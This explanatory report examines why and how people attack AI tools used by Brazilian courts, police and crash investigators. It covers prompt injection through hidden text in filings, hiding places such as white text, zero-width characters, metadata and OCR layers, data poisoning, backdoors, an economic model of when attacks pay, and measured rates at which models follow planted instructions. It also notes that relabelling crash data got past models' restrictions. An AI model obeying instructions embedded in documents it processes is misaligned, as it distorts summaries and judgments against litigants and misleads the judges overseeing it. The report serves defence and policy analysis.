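# Why and how people attack the AI used by courts, police and crash investigators

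## What AI does in courts, police work and crash investigation

Courts, police forces and crash investigators work largely from material that other people give them, such as a company's appeal, a witness's description of a burglary or a driver's account of what happened at a junction. Someone has to read, sort and summarise this material before a judge, prosecutor or investigator can act on it. Software now does part of that reading, and many of the people who supply the material have a stake in the result.

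Courts, police and crash investigators mainly use two kinds of AI. One is the *large language model* (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and reads and writes language in response to instructions. The same model can summarise an appeal, translate an interview or draft a judgment, depending on its instructions. It composes likely wording and does not check facts, so it can write fluent sentences that are false.

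A *legal text classifier* assigns a legal document to a category, such as case type, urgency, relevance or predicted outcome. It typically learns from documents that people have already labelled, and it outputs only a label.

### Courts

Brazil's National Council of Justice (Conselho Nacional de Justiça, CNJ), which oversees the administration of the country's courts, surveyed 51 of them in November 2025. According to CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), 33 had AI in production and ten more were planning, building or testing it. The other eight had none, but all expressed interest. Most respondents worked in IT, so the survey is a better guide to which tools exist than to how much judges rely on them.

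A companion report, CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), lists 157 AI projects at 43 courts. Respondents could name up to five tasks for each project. The most common was summarising (69 projects), followed by classifying documents or cases (59) and drafting text such as orders and judgments (56). Nineteen projects triage or distribute incoming cases. Most of the projects are new, with 61 started in 2024 and 67 in 2025. At the time of the count, 92 were in regular use.

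The caseload of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional federal law, shows why courts want such tools. Its 33 justices received 508,666 cases in 2025, more than 15,000 each. In February 2025 the court launched STJ Logos, an LLM-based system that its own staff developed. Logos analyses case files, answers questions about them in a chat window and helps draft decisions. STJ's *Relatório do Presidente* (2026) counts 261,117 decisions drafted with Logos's main features between February 2025 and June 2026. That is roughly one in four of the court's decisions in that period, if it kept up its 2025 pace.

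The court also reports that output rose by about 25% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026 in the offices that used Logos for at least a quarter of their drafts. Some of that rise may be due to the 350 temporary judges the STJ brought in to help those same offices over the two years, so the volume of drafts is a more reliable figure. In June 2026 the court finished a separate AI tool that supports decisions on whether an appeal is admissible.

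Among the lower courts, the labour courts have Galileu, a tool from the regional labour court of Rio Grande do Sul (TRT4). The labour courts' *Relatório Executivo* (2025), with data from July of that year, lists it as in production and describes it as a tool that reads filings, writes reports and helps draft decisions. According to a TRT4 course outline, it also triages appeals and drafts the orders that admit or reject them.

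Nine of the 24 labour courts in that report said they had no AI initiatives. The report lists projects for the other fifteen, so by elimination the nine are the courts for Bahia; Ceará; Paraná; the Federal District and Tocantins; Amazonas and Roraima; Campinas; Maranhão; Goiás; and Rio Grande do Norte. Paraná's court, TRT9, has since described a triage tool that extracts summaries from case files and an assistant that examines appeals, with human validation at every step.

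### Police

In *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) list 15 policing tasks that LLM-based tools could perform in England and Wales. They chose uses that forces could plausibly adopt within five years, and many are already at the trial or proof-of-concept stage. The list does not show how many forces have adopted them.

| Stage | Tasks on the list |
|---|---|
| Community policing and offender management | Answering officers' questions from a store of policy and regulations |
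| Intelligence | Summarising written reports; summarising charts and other graphics; summarising video, for example from body-worn cameras; searching video for a described person or object; redacting text, images or video |
| Investigation | Transcribing interviews; translating transcripts; suggesting questions for a witness; writing a chronological witness statement from a transcript; picking out key words; finding passages in different statements that support one another; listing points the prosecution must prove that a statement leaves open; answering risk-assessment questions from an interview |
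| Charging decision | Writing the police report that summarises the case |

Several of these tasks rely on the output of another. A tool transcribes the interview, a second step turns the transcript into a statement, and a third uses the statement for the police report. A prosecutor, or for lesser offences a police officer, then decides whether to charge. Calder and colleagues point out that if the defendant pleads guilty, that report forms the basis of the prosecution. So a mistake in the transcript can reach the prosecution without anyone checking the recording.

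Hertfordshire Constabulary has tried out part of this sequence with a tool called ADA, which generates witness statements in the standard police form. Calder and colleagues expect most police tools to use general-purpose commercial models with little retraining for police work.

### Crash investigation

A crash produces an officer's narrative, photographs, perhaps dashcam video, and a table of coded facts about the weather, the road and the vehicles. Researchers have tried LLMs on most of this. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (Karim, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Zhen and colleagues turned tables of crash data into written narratives and asked three models to classify how severe each crash was. The models did better when the prompt made them reason through the causes of the crash first, and also when the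 researchers reworded sensitive labels such as "Fatal accident", which had triggered the models' built-in restrictions. To identify hazards, Abu Tami and colleagues had models that accept images answer questions about frames from driving videos.

Crash severity is a separate question from fault, but a model that uses driver behaviour, road conditions and vehicle type to explain a crash has already processed most of the information an insurer or a court would use to assign blame. These are research set-ups, and they don't show that any investigating authority relies on an LLM to decide who caused a collision.

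### One document, from the party to the decision

Suppose an employer in Rio Grande do Sul has lost a wage claim and wants to appeal to the national labour court. Its lawyer writes the appeal, saves it as a PDF and uploads it. Until then, the employer's side controls everything in the file, including the argument, the attachments and things that do not show on the page, such as metadata, comments and hidden layers.

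The court's software then extracts the text, using optical character recognition (OCR) to turn scanned pages into characters. The court chooses this software, but a litigant makes the file it processes. CNJ's *Nota Técnica n. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026), a technical note to Brazilian courts about attacks on their AI, treats this stage as critical. Words too small or too faint for a judge to notice can look like any other words in the extracted text. A difference between what software, a human reader and a model each get from the same file is called a *perception gap*.

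Next the application assembles the prompt, which is the text the model will read. It combines the court's standing instructions, for example to summarise the grounds of appeal, with the extracted text. It may also add precedents or rules from a document store, a design called *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Karim and colleagues describe a system that searches the store with the user's question, attaches the results to the prompt, and then has the model write an answer from them. RAG lets a court add new case law without retraining the model. It also makes invented content less likely, though Calder and colleagues note that the model can still invent content, for instance when the search misses the right document.

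Court staff normally control the instructions and the store, but they have much less control over the model itself. In the November 2025 survey, 24 courts named Google's Gemini and 21 named OpenAI's GPT among the models they used. Twelve courts got their AI through personal accounts, six of them free. Itabira Online, a regional news site, reported that the CNJ's rules let judges contract a chatbot themselves if their court offers none, provided they respect the council's risk criteria. When a judge does this, the court may control neither the extraction nor the instructions, and it may keep no record of either.

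The model returns a label, a summary or a draft. In the Galileu workflow that TRT4 teaches, it returns a draft order with an analysis of the grounds of appeal and a summary of the decision being appealed. An official reads the draft and may edit it, then a judge signs it. Only the signed order has legal force, and in that sense the AI's output is advisory.

How reassuring that is depends on the task. A judge who doubts a summary can open the file, but the summary was meant to save her from reading it. A draft order already contains a conclusion, so the reader has to find a reason to depart from it. In triage, a label can send a case to a particular queue, or to the back of one, before any judge has looked at it.

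*Automation bias* is the tendency to check an automated result less carefully than one's own work. The CNJ warns in its note that human supervision may become a formality, especially where caseloads are high, unless reviewers can see which passages the output came from, which passages looked suspicious and what the system was supposed to do. In the survey, 16 of the 51 courts automatically recorded the use of generative AI in judicial decisions or other acts, and 13 kept no specific record.

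### Attack and error

An AI system's *attack surface* is the set of points where an outsider can supply or alter something the system will process. For a court, this includes the filing, its attachments and metadata, and any document that later enters the store. For a police force, it includes the contents of a seized phone and the words of a witness.

*Prompt injection* means placing text in material that an LLM will read, so that the model treats the text as an instruction. In court, a party could include a passage in an appeal that addresses the summarising model instead of the judge. The party needs no access to the court's computers, because the court feeds the file to the model. The CNJ's note lists possible effects: a distorted summary, a missing argument, a bias towards one side's thesis or a changed priority. The CNJ is mainly concerned with outsiders who only submit a document,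 but Calder and colleagues also apply the term to someone who types the attack directly into the police tool.

An *adversarial example* is an input altered to change a model's answer without changing what the input means to a person. It need not contain any instruction. For example, a claimant might reword a complaint without changing any facts and find that the classifier now marks it as urgent. Such rewording is hard to regulate because most of advocacy is choosing words for their effect on the reader.

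*Data poisoning* means corrupting the data a model learns from or the document store it searches. The attacker acts before the case they want to influence, and the damage can reach any later case that draws on the same data. Courts that build AI on their own records, as 46 of the 51 in the CNJ survey did, are at risk because those records probably include litigants' filings. Only about a third of the courts surveyed reported a formal process for vetting data before use, and about one in ten had no vetting.

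A *backdoor* is a behaviour planted in a model during training that appears only in response to a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase. Without the trigger the model works normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Planting one requires some influence over the training, which a supplier has but most litigants do not.

For any of these, experimenters usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted.

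AI makes many mistakes even when nobody attacks it. LLMs cite precedents that don't exist. In the Hertfordshire trial, ADA wrote into a witness statement that "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", although nobody in the interview had described the woman. Some of the intelligence behind the 2025 decision to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a football match was wrong. The chief constable of West Midlands Police traced an erroneous result about a match against West Ham to Microsoft Copilot. The force had believed that it came from a Google search.

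Errors like these do harm. Calder and colleagues argue that a draft statement containing an invented line should go on the schedule of unused material, where the defence could use it to cast doubt on a truthful witness. But such an error is accidental and might as easily have hurt the other side, whereas an attacker deliberately pushes the result in a chosen direction.

A court that tests its AI summariser on a thousand ordinary appeals learns how often the summariser makes mistakes when nobody is trying to mislead it, but almost nothing about how it handles an appeal written to do so.

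A model's mistake and a successful attack can be impossible to tell apart from the output alone. A summary that drops the respondent's best argument looks the same whether the model overlooked the argument or obeyed an instruction to leave it out. The CNJ's note accepts that a summary may seem impartial even when a hidden command has affected it. To find out what happened, someone has to go back to the file and look for the cause of the omission.

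Brazilian courts were late to make this distinction. When the CNJ reported the courts' main worries in November 2025, invented content and data protection ranked highest, and manipulation by litigants was not listed separately. Seven months later, the council told the same courts that prompt injection was no longer a hypothetical risk.

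## What an attacker stands to gain

Lawsuits and criminal investigations give people a strong reason to mislead whoever reads their documents, and the reason is just as strong when the first reader is an AI system. A single decision can cost someone years of wages or send them to prison. In most disputes, one side's gain is the other's loss. If an employer gets an award cut by R$100,000, for example, the worker receives R$100,000 less. An attacker may need only one summary or label that favors their side, rather than a general failure of the court's AI.

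This rivalry also offers some protection, because the other side has a financial interest in finding the attack. In *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, Sagin, who chairs the AI commission of the Mato Grosso bar, tells lawyers to copy the full text of an opponent's PDF into a plain text editor before giving the file to an AI tool. This reveals white text on a white page within seconds. He wrote the article after a labour court in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, fined two lawyers for hiding an instruction in a worker's claim. The employer in that case never responded to the claim, so nobody on the other side was looking for hidden text.

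Someone with a stake in the outcome also writes the material the AI is given, and officials have to read it. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about digital forensics, the examination of seized phones and computers. An office worker can delete an email from a stranger, but an examiner can't skip a suspect's chat log even if the suspect may have tampered with it. Nor can a judge ignore an appeal filed on time and in the proper form.

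Judgments are also hard to reopen. Once the time for appeal has run out, courts let most decisions stand so that disputes can end. A losing party who finds a hidden instruction two years later can easily show that it was in the file, but will find it much harder to show that it changed the result. Sagin thinks that proof of serious contamination would only open a debate about whether the decision is void.

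### Who might attack, and what they want

Litigants want to win money or avoid paying it. A claimant benefits from a summary that leaves out the claim's weak points, and a defendant from one that leaves out its strong points. A draft judgment is a better target for both because it already contains a result. According to Rondônia Digital's *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados*, a round-up of Brazilian sanctions, a labour court in São Paulo fined two defence lawyers who had hidden an instruction to draft a judgment dismissing the claim.

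An attacker can target the opposing side's AI instead of the court's. The Parauapebas lawyers say that they aimed their instruction at the AI that opposing lawyers might use to write the defence, and that they never meant to influence the judge. If such an attack works, the claimant faces a weak defence and can win even if the judge uses no AI.

A criminal defendant's liberty is at stake, and a guilty suspect can benefit as much from a wrecked investigation as from a favourable one. Breitinger and colleagues list several aims a suspect might have: suppressing true evidence, fabricating evidence, pinning an act on someone else, disrupting the analysis, and discrediting the forensic tool so that a court may refuse to admit its results. They add another that older forensic software didn't make possible in this form, which is finding out that an examination has begun. If an AI agent examining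 a phone can reach the internet, text on the phone might get it to send a signal that alerts the suspect.

Lawyers have their own stake in a case, including a fee, a reputation for winning and the client's future business. Their risks also differ from their clients'. The Parauapebas court fined only the lawyers, reasoning that only a lawyer drafts the claim. Lerer notes in *When Text Became a Weapon* that the client paid none of the fine and won part of his case. Rondônia Digital reports that in September 2026 the STJ instead fined the client, a municipality, 10% of the value of the claim over a hidden command in an appeal that the municipality's own lawyer had signed.

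A hidden command in a filing doesn't prove that the person who signed it had a motive. Rondônia Digital warns that such commands can travel in templates downloaded from the internet and in other people's drafts. Brazil's Supreme Court fined a criminal defence lawyer R$5,000 on 30 September. He said a colleague had handed him the finished document, according to Folha Popular's *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, but the court did not accept this.

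Rondônia Digital's round-up names no insurers, vehicle makers, police or prosecutors as attackers, so their motives have to be inferred. An insurer pays less if the investigation puts more of the blame on the other driver, and small gains add up over thousands of claims. If it disputes 10,000 claims a year worth R$10,000 each, raising its chance of winning by one percentage point is worth R$1 million a year. It also has a lot to lose, because an employee might reveal the tampering, and the discovery of one doctored report would cast doubt on all the others.

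A vehicle maker may have more at stake in a crash investigation than the damages from that crash. A finding of driver error costs the maker nothing, but if the investigator concludes that the brakes failed, every other owner with the same complaint can cite that conclusion, and a regulator may order a recall.

Police officers and prosecutors don't receive money awarded in a case, but they may want a charge, a conviction or a closed case. They supply much of the material and may also run the tool that summarises it. An officer who wants a one-sided summary may therefore be able to ask the tool for one directly, without hiding an instruction in the material. The defence would struggle to detect this without seeing what the officer had typed.

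The last group has no formal role in the case. Breitinger and colleagues include accomplices and third parties who want to frame or clear someone. A person who plants a hidden instruction on somebody else's phone may not mind if the examiner finds it, because it will look as though the phone's owner was trying to cheat, and punishing the owner would help the attacker.

### When an attack pays

The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offenders as people who compare what they expect to gain with what they expect to lose. In his model a person who considers an offence worth Y believes that there is a probability P of getting caught and suffering a punishment equivalent to f. The expected benefit is

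E[U] = P × U(Y − f) + (1 − P) × U(Y)

where U converts money into how much the person values it. The person offends if this is better than staying honest. Y can include satisfaction as well as cash, and P is the offender's own estimate, which may be wrong.

An attack on a court's AI needs one change to the model. Becker's offender keeps Y even when caught, but a court that finds a hidden instruction before it gives judgment can disregard the instruction, so the attacker gets nothing for it. Leaving U out and counting only money, an attack pays when

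(1 − d) × g × B > d × F + c

Here d is the chance of detection and B is the amount at stake. The gain, g, is how many percentage points an undetected attack adds to the chance of winning. F is the sanction, and c is what the attack costs to prepare. The sanction doesn't depend on whether the attack succeeds. In the passages Sagin quotes from the Parauapebas decision, the offence is complete as soon as the lawyer files the document.

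According to Sagin, the claim was valued at R$842,500.87. The court fined the two lawyers 10% of that, or about R$84,250 (roughly US$16,000), and they are jointly liable for it. The legal maximum was 20%. TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem* quotes the judge's view that half the maximum was severe enough to punish and to teach.

Typing a hidden sentence takes a few minutes, so c is close to zero. If the attack raises the chance of winning by five points and the court catches one such attack in ten, the expected gain is 0.9 × 0.05 × R$842,500, or about R$37,900. The expected fine is a tenth of R$84,250, or about R$8,400, so the attack is profitable on average. If the court catches half of all attacks, the expected gain falls to about R$21,100 and the expected fine rises to about R$42,100, so the attacker loses money on average.

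The table shows how many percentage points the attack must add to the chance of winning to break even. In the third column, the lawyer receives an assumed 30% of whatever the client wins and pays the whole fine.

| Chance of detection | Someone who gets the whole claim and pays the fine | A lawyer with a 30% share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 3.7 points |
| 50% | 10 points | 33 points |
| 90% | 90 points | Never pays |

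No attack is worthwhile for the lawyer if the chance of detection is above 75%, even one that would turn a certain loss into a certain win. With the maximum fine of 20%, that limit drops to 60%.

The client in Parauapebas fits neither column, because he stood to receive most of the money and the court did not fine him. Counting only the money and the fine, any improvement in his chances would have been worth having. The judge thought it implausible that he knew about the instruction. But a fine that only the lawyer pays would do little to deter a client who does know and can find a willing lawyer.

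The table also assumes that the court finds the attack while it can still change the outcome. Discovery after a judgment that nobody can reopen deters far less, even if the fine is the same, because the winner pays the fine but keeps the money, as in Becker's original model. Someone with the whole stake then breaks even at 1 point if the chance of detection is 10%, at 5 points if it is 50% and at only 9 points if it is 90%.

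Some of these inputs favor the attacker. The court upheld only part of the claim, so the amount at stake was probably less than R$842,500, while the fine was a percentage of that full amount. If only half the claim was realistically at stake, every break-even figure in the table doubles.

The least certain input is g. It will usually be smaller than the attack success rate, because a distorted summary doesn't always change who wins. If a hidden instruction distorts one summary in five, and a distorted summary changes the result in one case in ten, the gain is two percentage points. At a 10% chance of detection, that is enough to make the attack worthwhile for someone who gets the whole claim, but not for the lawyer. If the judge reads the file properly, the chance that a distorted summary changes the result falls towards zero.

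Fines set by other courts change the calculation. A judge in Paraíba fined a lawyer a total of R$32,800 over suspected manipulation of AI, and PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026) reports that an appeal judge refused to suspend the fines. The Supreme Court's R$5,000 fine, in a criminal case, was a flat amount, which doesn't grow with the stake. Suppose a defendant would pay R$500,000 to stay out of prison and had to pay a R$5,000 fine himself. With a 50% chance of detection, the attack would be worthwhile if it improved his chances by just over one percentage point. With a 90% chance, it would need to improve them by just over nine.

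### What the sum leaves out

A lawyer risks more than a fine. The Pará bar suspended the two Parauapebas lawyers for 30 days and sent the case to its ethics tribunal, according to O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA*. Newspapers across the country have also printed their names next to the word "manipulate", and overturning the fine would not undo that. The lawyers deny bad faith and said they would appeal against the fine. Veja's *Justiça dos EUA cita caso brasileiro sobre tentativa de manipular inteligência artificial* reported in October that they were still contesting it.

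Prosecution is possible but uncertain. Sagin notes that some Brazilian legal scholars would apply the crime of procedural fraud, which carries three months to two years of detention, while others disagree. American law was no clearer in 2018. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) applied the main federal anti-hacking statute to hypothetical cases and could not say whether tricking a model counts as hacking. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) thought the statute might well cover altering a cheque image so that a bank's software reads a higher value, but doubted that courts would rule consistently on such cases. Both papers predate the use of LLMs in courts. This uncertainty matters more for people who aren't lawyers, because a lawyer who lies to a judge breaks professional rules whatever the hacking statute covers.

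The calculation also assumes that people are indifferent to risk. Many would turn down an even chance of winning R$100,000 or losing R$90,000, even though they would come out ahead on average. Such a person needs a larger gain than the table shows.

### Why a widely used product is a better target

A clumsy hidden sentence costs nothing, but a carefully tested attack takes time and skill. If the testing costs R$50,000 and the chance of detection is 10%, the break-even point for a single claim the size of the one in Parauapebas rises from 1.1 points to 7.7. If the same attack is used on fifty claims of that size, the testing cost per claim falls to R$1,000 and the break-even point to 1.2. Whether an attacker can reuse an attack this way depends on what they know about the system and how similar it is to others.

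Breitinger and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge:

- At K1, the attacker knows only that there may be an investigation.
- At K2, the attacker also knows what kind of tool the investigators use or what job it does, for instance that a model summarises chat logs.
- At K3, the attacker knows the product, the model, its standing instructions and the workflow around it.

A commercial forensic product comes with the same instructions and workflow for every customer, so someone who gets a copy can test attacks on it at home, as often as they like, without involving a real investigation. A suspect who starts at K1 can therefore get close to K3 without inside information, by correctly guessing which product the police use. Breitinger and colleagues say that older methods of defeating forensic examination have no equivalent to this.

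An attacker could gain something similar from legal research software. According to Mondaq, more than 200,000 law firms, bar associations and governments use one platform, vLex. In December 2025, researchers found a way to subvert its AI assistant, which they could in principle have used against any of these organizations. They told the company instead, and vLex fixed the flaw.

Tools that courts build themselves, such as Galileu and STJ Logos, are harder to study in this way because they aren't on sale. Labour courts in several regions share Galileu, though, so an attack that works in one may work in others. An outsider can also practise on the commercial models that many Brazilian courts run underneath their own software. That gives the outsider something close to K2, with a fair idea of how the model behaves but not the court's instructions or filters.

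An attack can be reused only against the same version of a product, because the product's built-in instructions probably change with each release. If the attacker doesn't know which product the investigators have, the attack has to work on several. Sagin describes LexIA, a court tool in Mato Grosso that lets the court switch between models from different companies, so an attack tuned to one model may reach a different one. Breitinger and colleagues also found that an attack's success depends heavily on the combination of model and exact wording. They haven't tested the commercial products that their argument is about, and they list how well attacks survive a change of version as an open question.

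Repeating an attack also increases the risk. If each filing has an independent 10% chance of detection, someone who uses the same attack in ten filings has a 65% chance of getting caught at least once. Sagin adds that Codex, the CNJ's national store of case documents, held about 3.6 billion documents as plain text in 2023, so an auditor who learns the wording of one attack could search for it in old cases. A person who develops an attack and sells it avoids these risks, because the buyers sign the filings.

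### Whether punishment deters people

One might object that few people would ever do this, because lawyers have careers to protect, the trick will probably fail, and the break-even figures assume someone who decides only by weighing gains against losses, the kind of person most courts rarely see.

A textbook published by Macmillan estimates the expected punishment for stealing a car in Minnesota at $15,479, counting only the wages a thief loses in prison. By that measure, a $20,000 car looks worth stealing. Most people still wouldn't consider it, because they would lose far more than wages, including job prospects, time with their family and their reputation. Some people who have little of this to lose do steal cars.

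Lawyers mostly belong to the first group. Suppose the lawyer with a 30% share expects detection to end her career and cost her R$2 million in future income, on top of the fine. At a 10% chance of detection, the attack would have to add about 92 points to her chance of winning to break even, which is implausible. A 30-day suspension that cost her R$20,000 would raise the break-even point only from 3.7 points to 4.6. Discipline deters lawyers if they believe they could lose their licence. The suspension in Pará doesn't yet show whether that belief is justified, because it came before the ethics tribunal had ruled.

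Professional discipline doesn't apply to people who have no licence. A man in Connecticut who represented himself hid messages in a motion, according to Mondaq, and when the judge ordered him to explain, he hid more in his next filings. The judge eventually sanctioned him by making him file on paper and in person. A suspect who expects ten years in prison has even less reason to worry about a penalty for tampering, and a third party who plants text on someone else's phone may never come under suspicion.

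An attack that nearly always fails can still be a good bet if it takes almost no effort and is rarely detected, because a gain of one or two points is then enough to justify it. People also misjudge the odds. The Connecticut man's messages could not have influenced the court's software, because the state's courts don't run AI on filings. The Parauapebas lawyers say they were targeting a defence that the employer never filed. Neither attempt looks carefully calculated, but courts mostly learn about the attempts they catch, and careful attackers are less likely to be caught.

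Courts can deter attackers who weigh the gains against the risks by raising the penalty or the chance of detection. Suppose an attack adds 20 percentage points to the chance of winning, and the attacker would keep the whole claim. At a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to reach 180% of the claim before the attack stopped being profitable, which is nine times the maximum that the Parauapebas judge could impose. If the fine stayed at 10% of the claim, the court would need to catch two in three attacks before judgment.

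## How a hidden instruction in a filing reaches the model

An attack on a court's AI works only if the planted text reaches the model and the model acts on it. The litigant can't see either step. The first depends on how the court's software turns a file into text, and the second on how the model treats that text.

### From the page to the text

A PDF is much like a set of drawing instructions. For each piece of text, the file records the characters, font, size, colour and position on the page. When a judge opens an appeal, a viewer program carries out these instructions and she sees the result. She can't see text that is the same colour as the background or positioned beyond the edge of the page.

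A language model often receives only the characters that an extraction program has collected from the file, without a picture of the page. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, call this process flattening. It can discard the text's position and font, the way the file draws the text, and the file's internal structure. Without that information, the model can't tell a sentence in ordinary black type from one that was invisible on the page.

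A font pairs each character code with a shape. Someone who tampers with that pairing can also make the page show one word while the extractor collects another.

A scanned page is an image, so the court's software has to run optical character recognition (OCR) to extract its text. White text on a white page is lost because the scanner never captures it. But many scanners also save an invisible layer of recognised text behind the image to make the document searchable. If the court's software reads that layer instead, it relies on text that the litigant supplied and that nobody normally looks at.

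Word, Excel and PowerPoint files have more places for text than a PDF page, and extractors differ in which ones they read. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, tested ten widely used extractors and found 31 places where at least one extractor's output differed from what a person sees. In 19 of them an extractor picked up hidden content, and in the other 12 it dropped visible content. Word extractors mostly dropped content, including headers, footers and the footnotes that often contain a contract's exceptions.

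Even visible content can change before it reaches the model. A spreadsheet can store 1,000,000 but display $1,000, because accountants like to show figures in thousands. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors passed on the stored number. Slides have no fixed reading order, so each extractor has to choose one. Li made a slide that a person reads as "Contractor indemnifies Client" but some extractors output as "Client indemnifies Contractor".

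Ordinary files contain hidden text too. Li examined 2,229 real documents from a collection of government files and from national open-data websites, and found it in 7% of the Word documents. A court that treated hidden text as proof of an attack would accuse many innocent people.

### Instructions and evidence in one stream

The court's application then joins its own instructions to the extracted text and sends both to the model as one sequence. The application can label the litigant's text, and developers can train a model to give the court's instructions priority. But the label is only more text in the sequence, and training only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the filing.

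Database programmers once had a similar problem and solved it. Suppose a court's website lets people look up cases by surname. A carelessly written program pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a surname can then change what the database does. Programmers call this SQL injection, after SQL, the language the commands are written in.

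The solution is a parametrised query. The program sends the database a command with a marked gap for the surname, and sends the surname separately. The database fixes the meaning of the command before it fills the gap, so it searches for whatever the visitor typed, even if that is a valid command. Breitinger and colleagues point out that an LLM has no such separation, because instructions and data share one channel.

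A database can match a surname letter by letter without interpreting it, but it is hard to see how a summariser could handle an appeal that way, because it has to work out what each sentence is for. Many of those sentences are requests to do things like overturn the award, exclude the witness or disregard the late document. The model has to report these requests without carrying them out, while still carrying out the court's request for a summary.

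Some planted text isn't clearly a request. Breitinger and colleagues give the example of a note saying that somebody has already verified a file as irrelevant. A person reads this as a claim to check, but a model may take it as an order to leave the file out. They conclude that a defender can't tell from the words alone how a model will read such a note.

### What each reader sees

Breitinger and colleagues describe the perception gap between readers by distinguishing content a reader notices, content a reader processes but can't judge, and content a reader can't examine at all. The table simplifies their comparison. It assumes an extractor without OCR, a person who looks only at the displayed page, and a model that accepts only text.

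| Content of the file | Extraction tool | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Collects it | Reads it | Receives it |
| Invisible text, such as white on white | Collects it | Sees a blank space | Receives it |
| Metadata, such as the location stored in a photo | Collects it | Doesn't see it | Receives it if the tool passes it on |
| Text inside an image | Can't collect it | Reads it | Doesn't receive it |

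Invisible text suits an attacker best because the model reads it but the person who might object doesn't see it. With text inside an image, the person can read it but the model may miss it. A scanned letter that destroys an employer's case may be obvious to the judge but missing from the summary, even if nobody has attacked the system.

The entries in the table depend on the software and on how the person reads the filing. With OCR or a model that accepts images, the scanned letter reaches the model, but so might lettering too faint for a person to notice. An examiner who reads the extracted text instead of the displayed page will see the white text immediately.

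### Hiding places and feared effects

The CNJ lists the places where an instruction might sit:

- the body of a filing or an attached document
- hidden text or an invisible layer
- a file's metadata or comments
- an image that the court will put through OCR
- the document store that a RAG system searches

A month earlier, the intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais state courts (CIJMG) had warned judges in its own note. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026) adds zero-width characters and messages spelled out by the first letters of successive paragraphs. It also lists image captions, bibliographic references and the last pages of long documents as places to hide instructions. Attackers may leave the text there visible and rely on nobody reading that far, in which case a filter that removes invisible text would miss it.

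In the appeal by the employer from Rio Grande do Sul, a slanted summary might give the employer's grounds in detail and the worker's reply in one line. It could also leave out an argument, such as the worker's point that the employer had missed the deadline. If the tool also sorts cases, a hidden instruction could change the appeal's priority. The CNJ also fears a simulated conclusion, where a tool that should only summarise returns something that looks like a ruling, and says an attack might expose restricted information.

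A court could notice some of these effects more easily than others. A simple program can search the output for a leaked password or a sentence granting the appeal, because these have a recognisable form. A slanted summary is harder to detect because it contains no forbidden words to search for, and every sentence in it may be true.

### How often models follow planted instructions

Most of the measurements come from models that grade or compare texts, which researchers call LLM judges. The name has nothing to do with courts, and an LLM judge might mark homework or choose the better of two chatbot answers. LLM judges are still a useful comparison for a court tool that assesses filings, because in both cases the writer wants a particular result.

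Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Easily Fooled?*, tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on PDFs containing one or two questions such as 1 + 2, in multiple-choice or true-or-false form. The sums were so easy that a wrong answer was unlikely to be caused by the question's difficulty. Some PDFs also contained a line, in black or white text, telling the model which answer to give.

The table counts the single-question files in which the planted answer was wrong. There were seven for each combination of model and colour, with one recorded answer per file.

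| Model | Gave the planted answer, white text | Gave the planted answer, black text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| GPT-o3 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

GPT-4o even gave answers that weren't among the options, which is hard to explain unless it was following the instruction. The last three models in the table work through a problem before they answer, and none of them gave the planted answer when the instruction was in white text.

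That doesn't prove they can resist hidden text. If a service passes on only the extracted characters, black and white text should look the same to the model. DeepSeek-V3 followed all seven instructions in black text and none in white, so the white text may never have reached it. When Guo and colleagues showed the models screenshots of two of the files, none detected the white text. A court can't assume that its own extraction software would also lose the text.

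The study also shows why an attack success rate needs a baseline, meaning the model's answers when nobody attacks it. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked "1+2=3" as false even without any planted text. A researcher who had tested it only on a file with a planted instruction to answer "false" would have counted that mistake as a successful attack. One of the study's baselines also looks wrong, because in the two-question multiple-choice test, DeepSeek-V3's answers to the clean file change with the planted instruction even though that file doesn't contain it.

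*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, includes higher success rates. One of the studies, by Maloyan and Namiot, tested attacks on five models doing tasks such as judging arguments and reviewing code. Attacks succeeded on average 50% to 68% of the time against models that anyone can download, and 27% to 44% of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. A plain order to override the task worked better than one of the more elaborate methods.

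Shi and colleagues used a computer to write the planted text and adjust it until the model was likely to choose the attacker's answer. According to the review, this succeeded 89% to 99% of the time on average, against about 40% for the best handwritten text. The attacker controlled one of the competing answers and didn't know the others, roughly like a litigant. Text tuned on a freely available model also worked on commercial ones, 88% of the time on Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% on GPT-4.

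According to Al Masoud and colleagues, models that judged translations were much easier to mislead than models that judged mathematics, and models that scored a single text were easier to mislead than models that compared two. A court tool that gives each appeal its own urgency score seems closer to the more easily misled kind in both respects. In one test of 15 attacks on 12 models, rewording the judging model's instructions changed its robustness by as much as 40 percentage points. A court therefore can't infer its own risk from the success rate of attacks on another system, even if both use the same model.

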